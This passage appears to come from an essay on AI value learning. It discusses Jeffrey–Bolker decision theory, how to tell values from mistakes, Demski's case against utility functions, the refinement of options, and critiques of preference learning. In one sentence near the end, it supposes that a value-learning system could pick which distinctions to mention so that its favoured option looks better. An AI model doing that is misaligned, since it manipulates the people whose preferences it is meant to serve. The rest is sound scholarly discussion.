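Both employees value a refund at 7 and asking for the product back at 3.6. Now suppose the shop's records show that 30% of such customers lie. A refund is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 to the first employee and asking is worth 2.8, so the robot should ask. A refund is worth 11.4 to the second employee and asking about 5, so the robot should give the refund. A robot that has learned only the values of whole acts can't tell which employee it is helping.

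Chatbot developers usually ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict these choices, and use the reward model to train the chatbot. Nobody has to list any states, but people's choices depend partly on beliefs that the comparisons don't record. Someone who thinks antibiotics cure colds will prefer an answer that recommends them, and the reward model will learn to favour such answers.

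Ranking two answers is different from ranking two pieces of news, even though the texts may look like Jeffrey's propositions. A patient may prefer the answer that says her tumour is malignant, because she thinks it honest, while hoping it is false. She also has to pick an answer when she finds the two incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this forced choice will make her look irrational to the learner, since she may pick the other answer next time.

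### Telling values from mistakes

If people always chose the option they considered best, a program could learn a good deal about their preferences by watching them in enough different situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases.

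A man always takes the lift to his office on the fourth floor. He may prefer the lift and do what he likes best, or prefer the stairs and always do what he likes least. Or he may have no preference and take the lift out of a habit that no preference could change. Most of us would guess that he wants to climb the stairs for his health but gives in to laziness every morning. More observation won't decide between these accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann give the program a full description, from the start, of what the man would do in every situation, and all four accounts still fit.

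Choosing the simplest account would not reliably pick out the sensible one. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of its planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the man's behaviour, so no account can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The first three accounts are among the simplest because they add almost nothing to that description, since "he wants whatever he does" takes about a line of code. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the sensible account gives a man who wants to be unhealthy and is bad at it, and this account is about as simple as the original.

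Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the first three, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account was the shortest. Even with these gaps in the argument, the program would still need a reason to reject the reversed account.

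People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that a program that learns human values will need some too.

The Jeffrey–Bolker framework suggests a fairly weak assumption. An observer could ask the man whether he would be glad to hear that he was going to take the stairs tomorrow. If he says yes, laziness becomes a better explanation than a love of lifts. His answer is also behaviour, and a planner that makes him say the opposite of what he wants could account for it. But it is easier to believe that people usually mean what they say about such things than that they always do what they think best.

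Later results avoid the problem by making assumptions about the planner. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If c is the loss from treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c is the loss from failing to treat someone who is, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. When every case is clear, any c between 0 and 1 fits the doctor's decisions, but doubtful cases help locate c by showing the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

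The number of decisions the learner needs is at most

ln(2/δ) / (density × ε),

where ε is the error it can accept, δ is the chance of a larger error, and the density says how many patients are close to the doctor's threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, it may take 738.

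The method still works if the doctor is imperfect in certain ways. If the learner knows that she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, it can work out the probabilities from those alone and proceed as before. If it has to discover what she ignores, it needs more decisions and some further technical conditions. But if it assumes only that her decisions are nearly as good as possible, it can't determine c, no matter how many decisions it sees.

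None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one, which excludes a doctor who wants to harm her patients and keeps failing. They also assume that the doctor and the learner both know how likely a heart attack is, given the patient's records. If her estimates differ, the learner will get her preferences wrong, as could happen with the language models' diagnoses.

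People may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. Suppose the system learning her preferences assumes only that her average loss from not choosing the best kind shrinks towards zero. It can then find her favourite by copying her last choice, but it can't find out how much she likes the rest. Thrillers may be worth 10 to her and comedies 9, or comedies may be worth only 1, and she could end up watching nothing but thrillers in either case. A service that ran out of thrillers would need to know which case was true.

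The learner does better if she keeps choosing other films with a probability that depends on how much she likes them. If she picks thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, the exponential formula gives a gap in value of ln(73/27), or about 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error shrinks over time as her own estimates improve. But the learner must know how sensitive her choices are to value. If they are twice as sensitive as it thinks, the true gap is half its estimate.

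### Values over a person's own concepts

All these learners describe the world in their own terms. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, objects to a common picture of how utility fits into such a description. In this picture, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function is a computable rule that assigns a number to every world. Someone who cares about beauty would have to have a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

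Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, tables are as basic as quarks, and the agent never has to assign a value to a complete world. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

The difference matters when a system's picture of the world changes. A system might describe everything as particles and work out which arrangements of them contain a happy child. If physicists then replace particles with fields, its utility function no longer applies to anything it believes exists. A system that attaches value to "my daughter is happy" can keep that value and has to revise only its beliefs about how her happiness relates to the fields.

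A follower of Savage could reply that consequences needn't be physical either, so "my daughter is happy" can be one of them. But Savage's consequences must settle everything the person cares about. If a father discovers that it matters to him whether his daughter is happy nearby or abroad, the old consequence must be split in two, and every act that led to it must be redefined in terms of the new ones. In Jeffrey's framework, the old proposition can be kept, and its value is the probability-weighted average of the values of the two new ones. This difference seems more important than the point about physics, since people draw new distinctions far more often than physicists replace their theories.

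Demski's other argument concerns computability. Suppose pushing a button on any day is worth 10 and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can report 10 when it reaches the push, but if there is no push it will go on reading forever. An agent can still calculate an expected value. Say it starts with a 20% probability that it will never push the button, a 40% probability that it will push it on the first day, 20% on the second, 10% on the third, and so on. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After one day without a push, the probability of "never" rises to 1/3 and the expected value falls to about 3.3. After two days, the probability is 1/2 and the expected value is 0.

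One reviewer of the post doubted that we need utility functions that no computer can calculate, and thought it wiser to understand the simple cases before generalising. The reviewer also showed that expectations can be just as hard to calculate. In the reviewer's example, someone chooses a computer program at random, and the button is pushed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. Anyone can simulate this day by day, but no computer can calculate the probability that the button is ever pushed, because that would require knowing how likely a random program is to stop. In a separate comment, Demski conceded having conflated three points. One can attach beliefs and values to propositions without caring about uncomputable utilities, and a system that learns human values probably has little need of them.

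The reviewer's other objection is harder to answer. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework doesn't specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions, or how their desirabilities should change as it learns about the world, so it offers only a hint of a solution to the problem of changing concepts. (The reviewer also pointed to a rival theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, that handles the problem while keeping a utility function.)

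### How could a learner find the propositions?

People's own sentences are an obvious starting point, and a language model can generate as many as needed. But two people can mean different things by "a safe neighbourhood", and a model's interpretation can differ from a person's. Bolker's conditions offer a partial check. If a couple would be about equally happy to live in either of two districts, and the learner interprets "a safe neighbourhood" as covering just those two, the couple should be about as happy with "a safe neighbourhood" as with either district. If they rank it well below both, the learner's interpretation is probably wrong.

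A learner could also use behaviour to find distinctions it is missing. Suppose a woman accepts some invitations to dinner and declines others that look the same to the learner. If she declines whenever a certain colleague is coming, "dinner with that colleague" should become a separate proposition. But she may be inconsistent. With enough distinctions, the learner could explain every choice she makes without attributing any mistakes to her, which brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in another form. The learner would do better to ask her whether the colleague matters, and to keep the distinction only if it also predicts her answers to later invitations.

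### The arborist and the baker

People may not have drawn the relevant distinctions. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. They can divide it or fight over it, and at first each thinks the two options equally good. Then they think about what they want the orange for, and the arborist wants the seeds while the baker wants the rind. They can now distinguish two ways to divide the orange, one that gives each the part they want and one that gives each the other part. The first is better for both than fighting.

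London and Mohseni call this refinement. The agent takes an option A and splits it into narrower options, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", that she hadn't considered before. She doesn't yet know what utilities u₁ and u₂ she will give them, or what probabilities p₁ and p₂, but she has expectations about all four. The theorem requires these expectations to agree with her present view of A:

U(A) = the expected value of (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

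The theorem requires that the agent not expect, on average, to think better or worse of A once she has thought about it. She must also be uncertain enough about the outcome to assign zero probability to u₁ and u₂ being exactly equal. If A is one of her best options, refining it will then increase the expected utility of her best option.

Once the arborist has split A into two versions, she can choose the better one, and the larger of two different numbers is always greater than their average. Suppose she values dividing the orange at 5 and expects one version to be worth 8 and the other 2, with equal probabilities, but doesn't yet know which is which. After thinking about it, she can choose the one worth 8.

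This holds without qualification only if thinking takes no effort. If each refinement takes a fixed amount of effort and the gains keep shrinking, she should stop when the next gain wouldn't be worth the effort. She also has to be able to choose between the narrower options. "I take the umbrella and it rains" is narrower than "I take the umbrella", but splitting the option this way doesn't help a walker who can't control the weather.

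One definition in the paper doesn't fit the theorem. Before stating the theorem, London and Mohseni define the expected utility of an act as its probability multiplied by its utility, and they take the act with the highest product to be the best, without giving a reason. The product is Bolker's measure ν, which is useful for calculating averages but not for choosing. If the arborist thinks she is 90% likely to divide the orange, which is worth 5, and 10% likely to fight, which is worth 8, the products are 4.5 and 0.8, so she would divide the orange just because she expected to.

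Refinement would also look harmful by this standard. Splitting the option worth 5 into equally likely versions worth 8 and 2 gives products of 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 and 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, both below the original 4.5. But the theorem and its proof compare only utilities, so the result still holds and the definition is probably a slip.

London and Mohseni also apply refinement to conflicts between values. Someone who has to choose between honesty and kindness may split "tell my friend that her novel is bad" into telling her at a party and telling her in private, with suggestions. If the private version is both the most honest and the kindest option available, they don't have to decide how much each value counts. The theorem establishes that this can happen, but not that it is likely.

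In bargaining, they prove that both sides can expect to gain from dividing the parts of a resource separately if they value the parts differently. A further theorem, about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, looks less secure. They claim that if one player refines an option, both can expect to gain, provided that the resulting changes in their payoffs are independent and average zero. The player who refines gains by choosing the better version, but the other player's payoffs for that version are as likely to have fallen as risen. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, these changes can cancel exactly, leaving the second player with no expected gain.

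A system that learns values could use refinement by asking the baker what she wants the orange for before dividing anything. This is easy to describe in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework because the narrower propositions are already in the algebra, although London and Mohseni suspect that similar theorems hold in Savage's. The theorem's condition on expectations could fail if the system chooses which distinctions to mention, because it could mention those that make its favoured option look good. A person who knew this should expect her opinion of that option to rise, so the theorem would no longer apply.

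### The case against preferences

Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, that some values may not fit on a single scale, and that expected utility theory provides no standard for which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to the systems' social roles and negotiated by the people affected. On this view, the robot in the online shop should apply a fair refund policy, whichever of the two employees it works with.

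*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the narrower objection that inverse reinforcement learning recovers how much someone values an outcome overall but loses the structure of values behind it. Two commuters may both prefer cycling to taking the bus, one to save money and the other for the exercise. If the bus becomes free, the first may switch, but the second won't. A program that has learned only that both prefer cycling can't predict this difference.

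This objection is weaker against the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which each commuter can rank "I take the bus and it is free" against "I cycle". With enough such comparisons, a learner could work out many of the reasons for a preference. But it would first have to identify free buses as a case to compare, and asking the commuters why they cycle would be quicker.

Negotiated standards don't remove the need for preferences either. To agree on a refund policy, the shop and its customers have to compare possible policies, and they may disagree about the effects of each. A mediator who wants to know whether they disagree about facts or values faces the same problem as the robot with two employees.
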